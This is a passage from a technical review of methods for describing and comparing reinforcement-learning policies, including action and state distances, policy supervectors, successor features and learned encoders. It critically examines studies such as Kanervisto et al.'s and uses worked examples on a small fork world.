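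Kanervisto and colleagues designed these worlds to support their case for comparing visited states, so action distance unsurprisingly does badly in them. Zhang and colleagues reused two of the worlds and added one of their own. They confirmed that randomness leaves action distance unchanged and reduces the distances based on transitions and values. Of the three distances, only the one based on transitions distinguished the policies in every world. It ignores actions with no effect, but it would also separate Up from Brittle Up because it averages over all states.

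*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) points out that state distance also has a flaw, because comparing densities ignores how far apart the states are. Suppose three agents cross a room along columns 1, 2 and 5 of a grid. No two share a cell, so D is 2 for every pair, even though the agents in columns 1 and 2 walk side by side. The earth mover's distance avoids this by measuring how far, on average, one density would have to move to become the other. It gives 1 for columns 1 and 2, and 4 for columns 1 and 5. It needs a sensible distance between states, which is easy to define for positions in a room but much harder for frames of a game.

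### Whose states to compare

Action distance also depends on which states the researcher includes. *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues, 2020) compared agents by running their evolved networks on a shared list of states and counting the states where their actions differed. The maze had 22 positions and four routes to the goal. Evolution produced about 48,000 agents, but many followed exactly the same path, and removing the duplicates left only 43.

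These 43 agents take different paths, but they don't represent every policy among the 48,000. Two agents that take the same path can act differently elsewhere, so this step would have discarded either Up or Brittle Up. The maze contained agents like Brittle Up. For example, the best agent chose correctly in the positions it visited but would have run into a wall from some of the others.

Across all 22 positions, the best agent differed from the third-ranked agent by eight actions, from the tenth-ranked agent by one, and from the worst agent by 16. The third-ranked agent also reached the goal, by another route. Some of its eight differences were real choices at forks, while others were in positions that at least one of the two agents never visited. The tenth-ranked agent's single difference made it run into a wall and fail. By action distance, the failing tenth-ranked agent was therefore much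 closer to the best agent than the successful third-ranked agent was. Similarly, Down is closer to Up than Brittle Up is.

Stork and colleagues' other task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it by moving a cart left or right. Here they compared the best agent with the agent ranked 1,000th out of 3,648, on states recorded by three different agents:

| Agent that recorded the states | Share of states where the two agents' actions differ |
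|---|---|
| Best agent | 33% |
| Agent ranked 2,000th | 24% |
| Agent ranked 3,500th | 4% |

All three rows compare the same two policies. On the best agent's states, many of their differences occur when the pendulum starts to fall shortly after being upright. The best agent steers against the fall, while the agent ranked 3,500th speeds it up. The lower-ranked agent probably drives the cart off the track almost immediately, so its recordings contain few such moments. In the extreme situations they do contain, the two agents mostly do the same thing.

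All three percentages are correct, but they are averages over different states:

difference = Σ w(s) · [1 if the two actions in s differ, otherwise 0],

where the weights w(s) add up to 1. On the fork, the difference between Up and Brittle Up is 0% if the weights come from Up's own density, 40% if all five states count equally, and 67% if the weights come from Down's density. Reporting such a percentage without saying where the states came from is therefore close to meaningless. To explain why one agent earns less than another, it makes sense to use states that at least one of them visits. To find out how a policy would cope after an accident, the researcher needs states from accidents, even if neither agent has ever had one.

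Stork and colleagues also tested which states to compare agents' actions in so that differences in actions correlated most closely with differences in reward. They calculated both differences for many pairs of agents and then the correlation between them.

| States used for each pair | Correlation, maze | Correlation, pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all recorded states | 0.27 | 0.36 |
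| All recorded states | 0.29 | not calculated |
| States the best agent visited | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| States both compared agents visited | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| States one of the two agents visited | 0.72 | 0.36 |

In the maze, the correlation more than doubled when the agents were compared on states they had visited. Stork and colleagues explain that networks act more or less at random in states they have never met, which adds noise to the comparison. They recommend using states that both agents have visited, although in the maze using just one agent's states gave a higher correlation. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a measure describes behaviour well, since a measure that perfectly matched reward would give Up and Down a distance of zero even though they behave differently.

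### Which measures track human play?

Comparing measures with something other than reward avoids this problem. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tested how well reward and three other scores tracked an agent's similarity to human players. Seven agents played three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge), and five of them also did a wood-collecting task in Minecraft, for a total of 26 combinations of agent and game and 2.1 billion time steps. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the game's reward using PPO. The other four came from two exploration algorithms, which reward an agent for finding things it can't yet predict, each used with and without the game's reward.

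To count visited states, the researchers shrank each frame to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They could then calculate three scores that require no reward:

- Input entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is high when an agent sees many different images x and sees them about equally often.
- Information gain measures how much an agent's experience reveals about what each action does.
- Empowerment measures how strongly the agent's actions influence the next image.

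Human similarity was the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. The table gives the correlations across all 26 combinations. The last column instead compares the agent's images with the humans' using Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Score | Correlation with reward | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with the alternative measure |
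|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Game reward | 1 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In Seaquest, reward and similarity to human players ranked the PPO and random agents in opposite orders. The PPO agent earned about five times as much reward per step as the random agent (0.76 against 0.15), but its similarity to human players was about half as high (0.0015 against 0.0031). An engineer who wants high scores would choose PPO, but these results give no reason to think that it plays more like a person than the random agent does.

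The size of the correlations is less convincing. Input entropy and human similarity are both calculated from the same record of visited images, so an agent that sees very few images will score low on both. The data for all four games include an agent that does nothing and scores at or near the bottom on every measure, which raises every correlation. In Minecraft, reward correlates at 0.96 with human similarity, but four of the five agents earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step, and the fifth, which did nothing, earned zero. Matusch and colleagues note that the correlations within single games are not statistically significant. The study also pools everything an agent saw while it was learning, so it compares whole training histories rather than finished policies.

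Reward's correlation drops from 0.67 to 0.26 under the alternative definition of similarity, so how much reward matters depends heavily on the definition used. Input entropy has the highest correlation under both definitions, which makes that result more trustworthy.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) later found a different pattern for information gain. Adults and children played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal. Players with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more of the game's achievements, but information gain had no such relationship. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying many actions in every state, even though most of them do nothing. This result does not contradict the earlier study, because resembling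 human players and exploring well are different outcomes. But if their explanation is right, information gain has the same problem as action distance, which also gives credit for actions with no effect.

### Different questions and real errors

Some of these disagreements arise because the two measures capture different things. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that comparing action probabilities reveals what an agent intends to do, even when the environment changes the outcome. If two agents have different policies but random moves override every action they choose, action distance correctly shows that the policies differ, while state distance correctly shows that the difference has no effect. A researcher who wants to know what would happen if the randomness stopped needs action distance.

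The disagreement leads to errors when someone uses a measure to answer the wrong question. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* gives the example of a football player who stands idle but keeps choosing different actions that don't affect the team's play. Measures based on actions can give such strategies high diversity scores. Training a team to maximise this kind of diversity may then produce policies that look alike to anyone watching. The opposite mistake is to take identical maps of visited states as evidence that Brittle Up is as safe as Up.

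Kanervisto and colleagues found that action distance worked best for one purpose, limiting how much each training update changes a policy. They trained agents in a grid where, at each location, one of five actions moves the agent forward, two send it back to the start and two do nothing. During each update, their program repeatedly compared the new policy with the old one and stopped the update if the distance between them passed a threshold. Although they built the grid to resemble the doorway world, limiting the change in actions gave better results than limiting the change in visited states.

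This probably happened because action distance was measured here as the largest difference in any single state, rather than the sum of the differences over all states. By that measure, Up and Down are as far apart as two policies can be, though they differ only at S. So action distance is weak at a doorway partly because it is added or averaged over states, and not only because it compares actions. This version also takes less work during training, because the program can compare two policies on states it has already recorded, whereas comparing densities requires new episodes.

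Zhang and colleagues also tested their descriptions by giving PPO's value estimator a short code for the current policy, so that it could apply what it had learned about earlier policies. They compared codes trained to reflect differences in actions, in transitions or in values. Codes based on values gave the highest return on all six control tasks, which makes sense because the estimator has to predict values. But on most tasks their lead over codes based on transitions was less than half the standard deviation between runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that no single description was best for every learning problem, though transitions were generally a good choice.

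Researchers can also use Zhang and colleagues' order to recognise disagreements that must be errors. Two memoryless policies with equal action probabilities in every state must have equal returns and densities. If a researcher measures a difference, either the sample is too small, the environment changed between tests, or one of the policies has a memory that the researcher overlooked. For example, if each average return has a standard error of 5 points, two averages for the same policy will differ by more than 14 points about once in 20 comparisons.

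Researchers can estimate this noise by splitting one policy's episodes into two groups and measuring the distance between them. On the fork, the average D between two groups of 100 episodes from Coin is about 0.08, so a distance of 0.08 between two agents tested in the same way would be no evidence that they behave differently.

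## Describing and comparing thousands of policies

A researcher comparing two agents can choose suitable states and measure the noise, but can't do this for every pair in a large collection. Training runs and evolving populations produce such collections as a by-product, and quality-diversity algorithms build them on purpose. The best-known of these algorithms, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best policy it finds in each. For a six-legged robot, behaviour might be described by the share of time each leg touches the ground. Dividing each leg's share into five levels gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, each of which can hold a different gait.

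According to Kanervisto and colleagues, researchers compare policies to study what training produces, to push an algorithm towards policies unlike those it already has, to match an expert's policy, or to limit how much one update changes a policy.

If comparing two policies takes a second, comparing all 450 million pairs among 30,000 policies takes 14 years. At a millisecond per pair it takes five days, and at a microsecond, seven and a half minutes. The slow work therefore has to happen once per policy, producing a description of fixed length, so that computing the distance between two descriptions takes only simple arithmetic. Storing the results is easy, since 450 million distances at four bytes each fill 1.8 gigabytes. Some questions require far fewer pairs. For example, following one policy through 50 checkpoints requires only the 49 distances between successive checkpoints.

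### Building a policy supervector

Policy supervectors meet both requirements. They start from a mixture of Gaussians, which describes a density as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped components:

p(s) = Σ wᵢ N(s; μᵢ, Cᵢ).

Component i of a mixture has a weight wᵢ, a mean μᵢ and a covariance Cᵢ, which sets its width in each direction. One way to compare policies is to fit a mixture to each and calculate the KL divergence between mixtures. That divergence has no simple formula, so a program has to estimate it by drawing points from one mixture and evaluating each point under both. With 64 components, 24 dimensions and 10,000 points, one comparison takes about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as subtracting two lists of means. Kanervisto and colleagues found that this took too much computation even for the hundreds of policy versions saved from a single algorithm.

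The solution comes from speaker recognition. The researcher runs every policy, pools all the recorded states, and rescales each dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm, then fits one mixture to the whole pool by alternating between estimating which component each state belongs to and adjusting the components to fit their states better. Speech engineers call the result a universal background model.

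Next, the program adapts this shared mixture to each policy in turn. For every state sₜ that the policy visited, it calculates the probability that the state belongs to component i:

p(i|sₜ) = wᵢ N(sₜ; μᵢ, Cᵢ) / Σ wₖ N(sₜ; μₖ, Cₖ),

where the sum runs over all K components. Adding these probabilities over the policy's states gives nᵢ, the number of states assigned to the component, which need not be a whole number. The program also calculates Eᵢ, the average of those states weighted by the same probabilities. The adapted mean lies between Eᵢ and the shared mean:

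αᵢ = nᵢ / (nᵢ + r),

μ̂ᵢ = αᵢEᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)μᵢ.

The relevance factor r controls how much data it takes to move a mean. Kanervisto and colleagues set it to 16. Suppose a component's shared mean is 0 in one dimension, and 48 of a policy's states belong to that component and average 2 in that dimension. Then α is 48/(48 + 16) = 0.75, and the adapted mean is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. With 16 states and the same average, the adapted mean would be 1, and with no states it would stay at 0.

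Joining the adapted means end to end gives the supervector. With 64 components in 24 dimensions, it has 1,536 numbers, however many states the policy visited. Because every policy starts from the same mixture, the first 24 numbers always refer to the same component, so a program can subtract one supervector from another. The distance between policies a and b is

d(a, b) = ½ Σ (μ̂ᵢᵃ − μ̂ᵢᵇ)ᵀ wᵢCᵢ⁻¹ (μ̂ᵢᵃ − μ̂ᵢᵇ).

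Kanervisto and colleagues keep only the variances in Cᵢ and set the other entries to zero, which simplifies the formula. For each number in the supervector, the program squares the difference between the two policies, divides by the variance, and multiplies by half the component's weight. In the example, a second policy with an adapted mean of −1.5 would differ from the first by 3. With a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.1, this dimension would add ½ × 0.1 × 3²/4 ≈ 0.11 to the distance. Comparing all 450 million pairs requires about 7 × 10¹¹ subtractions, which a workstation can do in minutes.

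The distance is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures. Kanervisto and colleagues also call it a proper metric, but the printed formula gives a squared distance, which can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never more than the total distance through a third. If three policies lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance between the outer two is 4, but the squared distances through the middle one add up to only 2. Taking the square root fixes this without changing the order of the distances.

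### What the adapted means leave out

A supervector contains less information than a density. Suppose a researcher pools episodes from Up and Down on the fork, and the mixture places one narrow component on each of the five cells. The component on u1 has its mean at u1. Adapting it to Up doesn't move the mean, because Up's states there average to u1. Adapting it to Down doesn't move it either, because Down never visits u1 and so α is zero. The other means don't move either, so Up and Down get identical supervectors, though the summed difference between their densities is 4/3. If a single wide component covered the whole fork, their supervectors would differ, because Up's average position lies on the upper route and Down's on the lower.

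A mean can therefore stay in place because the policy never enters that region, or because it visits the same states there as the average policy. Time spent in a region affects only α, which soon approaches 1. A policy with 480 states in a component has an α of 0.97, and one with 4,800 has 0.997, so a tenfold difference in time barely changes α.

The loss is smaller in continuous tasks, where each component covers many different states and two policies rarely have the same average within it. Kanervisto and colleagues note that the program could also adapt the weights, which would record the time spent in each region. They adapted only the means because this is usual in speaker recognition and their distance formula applies to means.

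Sampling noise is easier to estimate. If a policy's T recorded states were independent and spread over the components like the pool, two samples from that same policy would be about

K × (number of dimensions) / T

apart on average. This is the length of the supervector divided by the number of states. For the walker with 100,000 states, it is 1,536/100,000, or 0.015. Successive states are very similar, so the real noise is higher. If ten successive states carry as much information as one independent state, it rises to 0.15. More components add noise unless the researcher also records more data.

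### Tests on five control tasks

Kanervisto and colleagues tested this trade-off on cart-pole, Pendulum, Acrobot (a two-jointed arm that has to swing upwards), lunar lander and BipedalWalker. On each task they trained three PPO agents, saved 100 checkpoints per agent and recorded 200 episodes per checkpoint. They built supervectors with 1 to 64 components from 10 to 100 of those episodes, and repeated each setting three times. More episodes gave more accurate and stable distances. They recommend 100 episodes and 64 components as a starting point.

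Stable distances could still be wrong, so the researchers checked them against reward. They counted two policies as different if their average returns differed by more than a quarter of the task's range (100 points for the walker). They divided the average distance between all pairs by the average distance between different pairs. A ratio below 1 means that policies with clearly different returns tend to have supervectors that are farther apart than average. The ratio was below 1 except when there were many components and little data.

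This is a reasonable minimum test, but it can't show whether supervectors correctly separate policies with equal returns, and separating those policies is the main reason to use something other than reward. In lunar lander, the ratio also doubled when the number of components rose from one or two to 64, so the recommended 64 matched reward less well than the crudest setting. The loss of information in narrow components may partly explain this, though Kanervisto and colleagues conclude only that the right number depends on the task.

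The later version compared supervectors with other descriptions, including trajectory encoders and the binning that ran out of memory on the walker. Counting moves between cells takes especially large amounts of memory. Even with only two bins per dimension, the walker has 2⁴⁸ possible moves, so a full table with four bytes per move would need more than a petabyte. A mixture avoids this problem because it stores 64 components instead of every possible cell.

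### Up to 30,000 policies on one map

Kanervisto and colleagues wanted to know how evolutionary search differs from reinforcement learning. For each task they compared 10,000 to 30,000 policies produced by PPO, A2C, NEAT and CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws candidate networks from a bell-shaped distribution over weights, then moves and reshapes it towards the candidates that score well. The researchers recorded 100 episodes per policy and drew t-SNE maps of the supervectors.

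On the maps, the evolved policies covered a wide area, while each reinforcement learning run stayed within a smaller one. PPO's checkpoints formed long "snakes" in the harder tasks, while A2C's were more scattered. The CMA-ES policies spread out as performance improved and then drew together, matching the known behaviour of the algorithm's distribution over weights.

Much of the contrast between evolution and reinforcement learning arises because reinforcement learning checkpoints are successive versions of one policy, while an evolutionary population contains many mutated candidates at once, including bad ones. The maps cover only one run each of NEAT and CMA-ES, so they can't show how much another run would differ. The CMA-ES result is more interesting because policies with different weights can still behave the same way. However, t-SNE distorts the spread of a group, so the average supervector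 distance within each generation would be better evidence than the map.

The experiment shows that the method can handle large collections. All the experiments together took three to five days on a workstation or a small server, and the trajectories took up about 300 gigabytes of storage. To stay within 64 gigabytes of memory, the researchers fitted the shared mixture to 10 million states from 100 randomly chosen policies per run. They kept about 4,900 candidates from NEAT's run on the walker, so the mixture was fitted to states from roughly one in 49 of them. Kanervisto and colleagues warn that a mixture is misleading if it omits some policies' states. When a rare policy reaches a region outside the sample, the program has to assign those states to existing components, however badly they fit.

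### How far training moves a policy

Distances between supervectors can also measure how much a policy changes during training. PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. With a clip value ε of 0.1, pushing the ratio outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1 brings no further gain in the training objective. Kanervisto and colleagues trained five agents at each clip value, saved 50 checkpoints per agent, and added up the distances between successive checkpoints.

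| Training method | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.01 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 23.6 |
| PPO, ε = 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| PPO, ε = 0.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| PPO, ε = 1 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 |
| PPO, ε = 10 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 51.5 |
| A2C | 6.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 |

Tighter clipping mostly kept the visited states closer together, as PPO's designers intended. The clearest exception is the walker at ε = 0.01, whose visited states moved more than twice as far as at 0.1. The researchers found that policies usually change less between checkpoints as they improve, and that this agent struggled to improve, so its policy kept changing at a constant rate.

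Noise in each comparison also adds to the total distance. At the earlier example's 0.15 per comparison, a walker that didn't change would appear to travel about 7.5 over 49 comparisons. That would be a large part of the 10.7 in the table but a small part of the 61.8. The example assumes a number of states and a degree of similarity between them, so it only suggests how large the noise could be. Comparing two sets of episodes from each checkpoint would measure the actual noise.

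In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to copy a PPO expert's actions from ten recorded episodes of lunar lander or a harder version of the walker task. The copies' supervectors moved towards the expert's during training. The correlation between distance to the expert and reward averaged −0.465 (standard deviation 0.297 across runs), so the copies tended to get higher rewards as they came closer. Reward captured only part of what the distance measured.

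Supervectors have worked less well as part of training than as a way to analyse it. When Kanervisto and colleagues used distances to stop PPO's updates in a grid, limiting changes in actions worked better than limiting changes in visited states. They also tried their method in novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones. The algorithm must run new episodes to score each candidate, and a successful candidate may reach states that the shared mixture doesn't cover. Refitting the mixture changes the supervectors of all earlier policies, so the program has to recalculate them.

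### Replies to the main objections

A supervector is itself a summary of the states a policy visits, which is one of the four kinds of evidence that Kanervisto and colleagues criticised. They objected that earlier state maps needed a simple description of the state, such as a position on a floor, or relied on projections whose computation grows with the square of the number of points. Supervectors improve on both counts because they work with any fixed-length list of numbers, and t-SNE only has to process one point per policy instead of one per state. However, supervectors still can't separate Up from Brittle Up in ordinary episodes.

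The researchers accept that high-dimensional states remain a problem. Longer states require more data and memory, and collecting that data takes a long time in slow environments. Encoding images first, as they suggest, would not remove the problem. With a 512-number code and 64 mixture components, the supervector would have 32,768 numbers, which is short enough to compare quickly, but the mixture would still have to describe a density in 512 dimensions.

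They also acknowledge that the environment must stay fixed. This is practical in a simulator but difficult with a real robot, whose motors and sensors can change with temperature. If one robot runs in the morning and another in the afternoon, their supervectors may differ for reasons unrelated to their policies. No general rule determines what to include in the state. The researcher can add actions and rewards to the observations, but every addition makes the density harder to estimate.

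### Asking every policy the same questions

A policy can be described by its actions on a fixed list of states, without running new episodes. A program can present the same 1,000 states to every policy, whether it is a network or a set of rules, and join each policy's actions into a vector. Earlier work used this description to decide which robot policies to test first, and *π2vec* (Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2024), a later study of robot policies, adopted it as a baseline. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant called a network fingerprint, in which training also chooses the states.

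On the fork, this method separates Up from Brittle Up if the list includes l1 or l2, but it has the same weaknesses as action distance.

Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, chose actions for reasons of cost. They generated policies by giving networks random weights, and wanted to keep a varied set. Comparing the states and actions that each policy produces would have meant running a potentially vast number of policies in the environment. They instead calculated

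D = √Σ (π(sᵢ) − π′(sᵢ))²

over a sample of M states, and kept the policies with the greatest average distance to their nearest neighbours. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each network's weights into a few numbers and rebuild a network from them. Unlike the autoencoder that Chang and colleagues used on pole-balancing networks, it didn't have to reproduce the weights, only the actions. Tenedini and colleagues report that it compressed standard policy networks by up to five orders of magnitude and kept most of the behaviour they could express.

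Their justification for comparing actions is that, over an episode of H steps, the divergence between two policies' occupancies is at most H times the largest KL divergence between their action probabilities in any state. If that largest divergence is 0.001 and H is 1,000, the bound is 1, so tiny differences in action probabilities could still lead to a substantial difference in where the agent goes. A finite sample of states may also miss the one with the largest divergence.

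The same group soon returned to visited states. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, report that selecting policies by their actions often discarded rare, high-performing ones, and that the earlier method failed on harder tasks such as Hopper, a one-legged robot. They fit a Gaussian mixture to each policy's trajectories and score the policy by

H(dᵢ) + KL(dᵢ‖d),

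where dᵢ is the policy's state density, H is its entropy, and d is the average density of the whole population. The two terms combine into −Σ dᵢ(s) ln d(s), which is high when the policy spends its time in states that the population seldom visits. Suppose a population on the fork contains nine copies of Up and one Down. Up scores 1.17 and Down scores 2.63, so the selection keeps Down. Brittle Up would score the same as Up.

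This score also requires fewer comparisons. Kanervisto and colleagues rejected separate mixtures because they wanted the distance between every pair of policies, which means 450 million comparisons for 30,000 policies. Fraschini and colleagues compare each policy with one population average, which takes only 30,000. Their score can be used to find unusual policies but not to tell which ones resemble each other, since two policies can be equally unusual in different ways.

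The autoencoder in the 2026 work has a similar limitation. It is trained to make the rebuilt population as a whole visit the same states as the original. A network that rebuilt Up as Down and Down as Up would meet this goal perfectly. That is acceptable for a researcher who wants varied policies to train further, but not for one who wants to look up what a particular policy does.

### Turning episodes into codes

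Other methods train an encoder to turn whole episodes, or samples of states and actions, into short vectors. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) uses contrastive learning to place similar episodes close together. An extra term in the training objective stops the encoder from giving every episode the same vector by pushing the standard deviation of each number in the vector up to at least 1 and penalising numbers that vary together. The average vector over K episodes then describes the policy.

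Unlike a map of visited states, an encoder can retain the order of events within an episode. But averaging the codes loses the variation between episodes. Suppose an encoder gives the upper route a code of 1 and the lower route a code of −1. Coin takes each route half the time, so its average code is 0. A policy that always took a middle route with a code of 0 would have the same average.

Pacchiano and colleagues avoided this in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2020). They represent a policy by the distribution of its episodes' codes and compare two distributions with the Wasserstein distance (another name for the earth mover's distance). Each of Coin's codes is 1 away from the middle-route policy's code of 0, so the distance between the two policies is 1. Distributions describe random policies better than averages do, but comparing each pair takes more calculation.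 Coin and Alternating still have the same distribution, because it doesn't record the order of the episodes.

Quality-diversity search can also learn how to describe policies. AURORA, an algorithm Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, uses an autoencoder to compress a robot's sensor data into a vector, then compares these vectors to decide which policies count as different. Nobody has to choose measurements such as leg contact in advance. But a policy's vector changes whenever the encoder learns from new data, so the program has to recompute the vectors for the whole archive. The encoder may also keep differences that a person would consider irrelevant, such as the final position of a loose object.

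Tang and colleagues trained encoders to produce a code for each policy from either its network weights or pairs of states and actions. These codes helped PPO's value estimator use what it had learned about earlier policies, and average returns rose by about 40% on most of their tasks. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) trains an encoder on samples of states and actions together with the returns each policy earned. The goal is to produce codes from which a program can rebuild both the policy and its values, so that a search over the codes can find a policy with a desired combination of returns.

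Higher returns are evidence that a code is useful for training, but the code may still confuse policies that behave differently. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) points out that researchers usually evaluate such codes on control or prediction, and seldom test whether the codes can be used to identify which policy produced an unlabelled episode. Speaker recognition engineers routinely run the equivalent test on voices. A researcher could test supervectors the same way by splitting each policy's episodes into two groups, computing a supervector for each group, and checking how often a group's nearest match is the other group from the same policy. Supervectors would often confuse neighbouring checkpoints, but this would not be a flaw if the checkpoints behave almost identically.

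### Predicting where a policy would go

Scarpellini and colleagues try to describe where a robot policy would go without running it. They start with a large set of old recordings and a general-purpose image network that turns each state into a list of features φ(s). For each policy, they train another network to predict its successor features,

ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

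the discounted sum of the features that the policy would encounter after starting in s. Training uses the same idea as Q-learning. The prediction for one state should equal that state's features plus γ times the prediction for the next, with the policy choosing the next action. Averaging ψ over a fixed set of starting states gives one vector per policy.

If φ records which cell the agent is in, this vector is a discounted density from several starting points. With S and l1 as the starting states on the fork and γ = 0.9, Up's entry for l1 is ½, because Up passes through l1 once when it starts there and never when it starts at S. Brittle Up waits for ever when it starts in l1, so its sum from there is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and its entry is 5. The method separates the two policies without putting either of them in l1. But the recordings must include an agent waiting in l1. If they show only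 agents moving forward there, the network has to extrapolate the effect of waiting.

The table compares how well these vectors and vectors of actions predict the performance of new policies from a few policies with known returns. Regret is the gap in return between the best policy and the one predicted to be best, as a share of the task's range of returns, so lower is better. Correlation measures how well the predicted ranking matches the real one.

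| Task | Regret, actions | Regret, successor features | Correlation, actions | Correlation, successor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, real robot | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Inserting a gear, real robot | 0.578 | 0.267 | −0.545 | 0.618 |
| Inserting a gear, simulation | 0.427 | 0.298 | 0.650 | 0.502 |
| Metaworld, simulated arm | 0.232 | 0.153 | 0.347 | 0.460 |
| Kitchen, simulated arm | 0.221 | 0.070 | 0.326 | 0.591 |

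The advantage is clear for the real gear task, but not for block stacking, where the regrets have margins of ±0.083 and ±0.116 and the correlations are almost equal. The results also depend heavily on the image network. The first three rows give results for the network with the lowest regret on each task. On the real gear task, using changes in that network's features instead of the features themselves lowered the correlation from 0.618 to −0.109. For Metaworld and Kitchen, the researchers chose the network for each setting by testing candidates on policies with known returns. With one fixed image network, successor features often did no better than actions on Metaworld.

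When no returns were known, the method ranked policies much better than it estimated their returns. On one assembly task, its average error was 8.3 times the range of returns, compared with 0.34 times for a standard method, but its regret was lower, at 0.215 against 0.424. *Lever* (2026) uses *π2vec* vectors to choose among stored policies without running them, and notes that success depends on how well the recordings capture the relevant behaviour.

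### Choosing a description

The table assumes that all recorded episodes on the fork start from S.

| Description | New episodes from each policy? | Separate model for each policy? | Separates Up from Brittle Up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervector | yes | no, adapts a shared mixture | no |
| Mixture compared with the population average | yes | yes, a mixture | no |
| Actions on a fixed list of states | no | no | if the list includes l1 or l2 |
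| Average code of recorded episodes | yes | no | no |
| Successor features | no | yes, a network | if the starting states and recordings cover waiting on the lower route |

An engineer with a fast simulator and thousands of checkpoints can easily run new episodes, so supervectors are a practical choice, preferably with adapted weights as well as means. On a real robot, running episodes takes far more time and effort than computation, so actions or successor features are more attractive.

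Successor features are also hard to use at that scale because each policy needs its own network. If training one took ten minutes, training 30,000 would take 5,000 hours of computing. Scarpellini and colleagues worked with images but compared only 12 to 18 policies per task or camera view. Kanervisto and colleagues compared up to 30,000 policies, with at most 24 numbers per state. Neither experiment tested thousands of policies with high-dimensional states, although their claim about the older methods concerns that combination.
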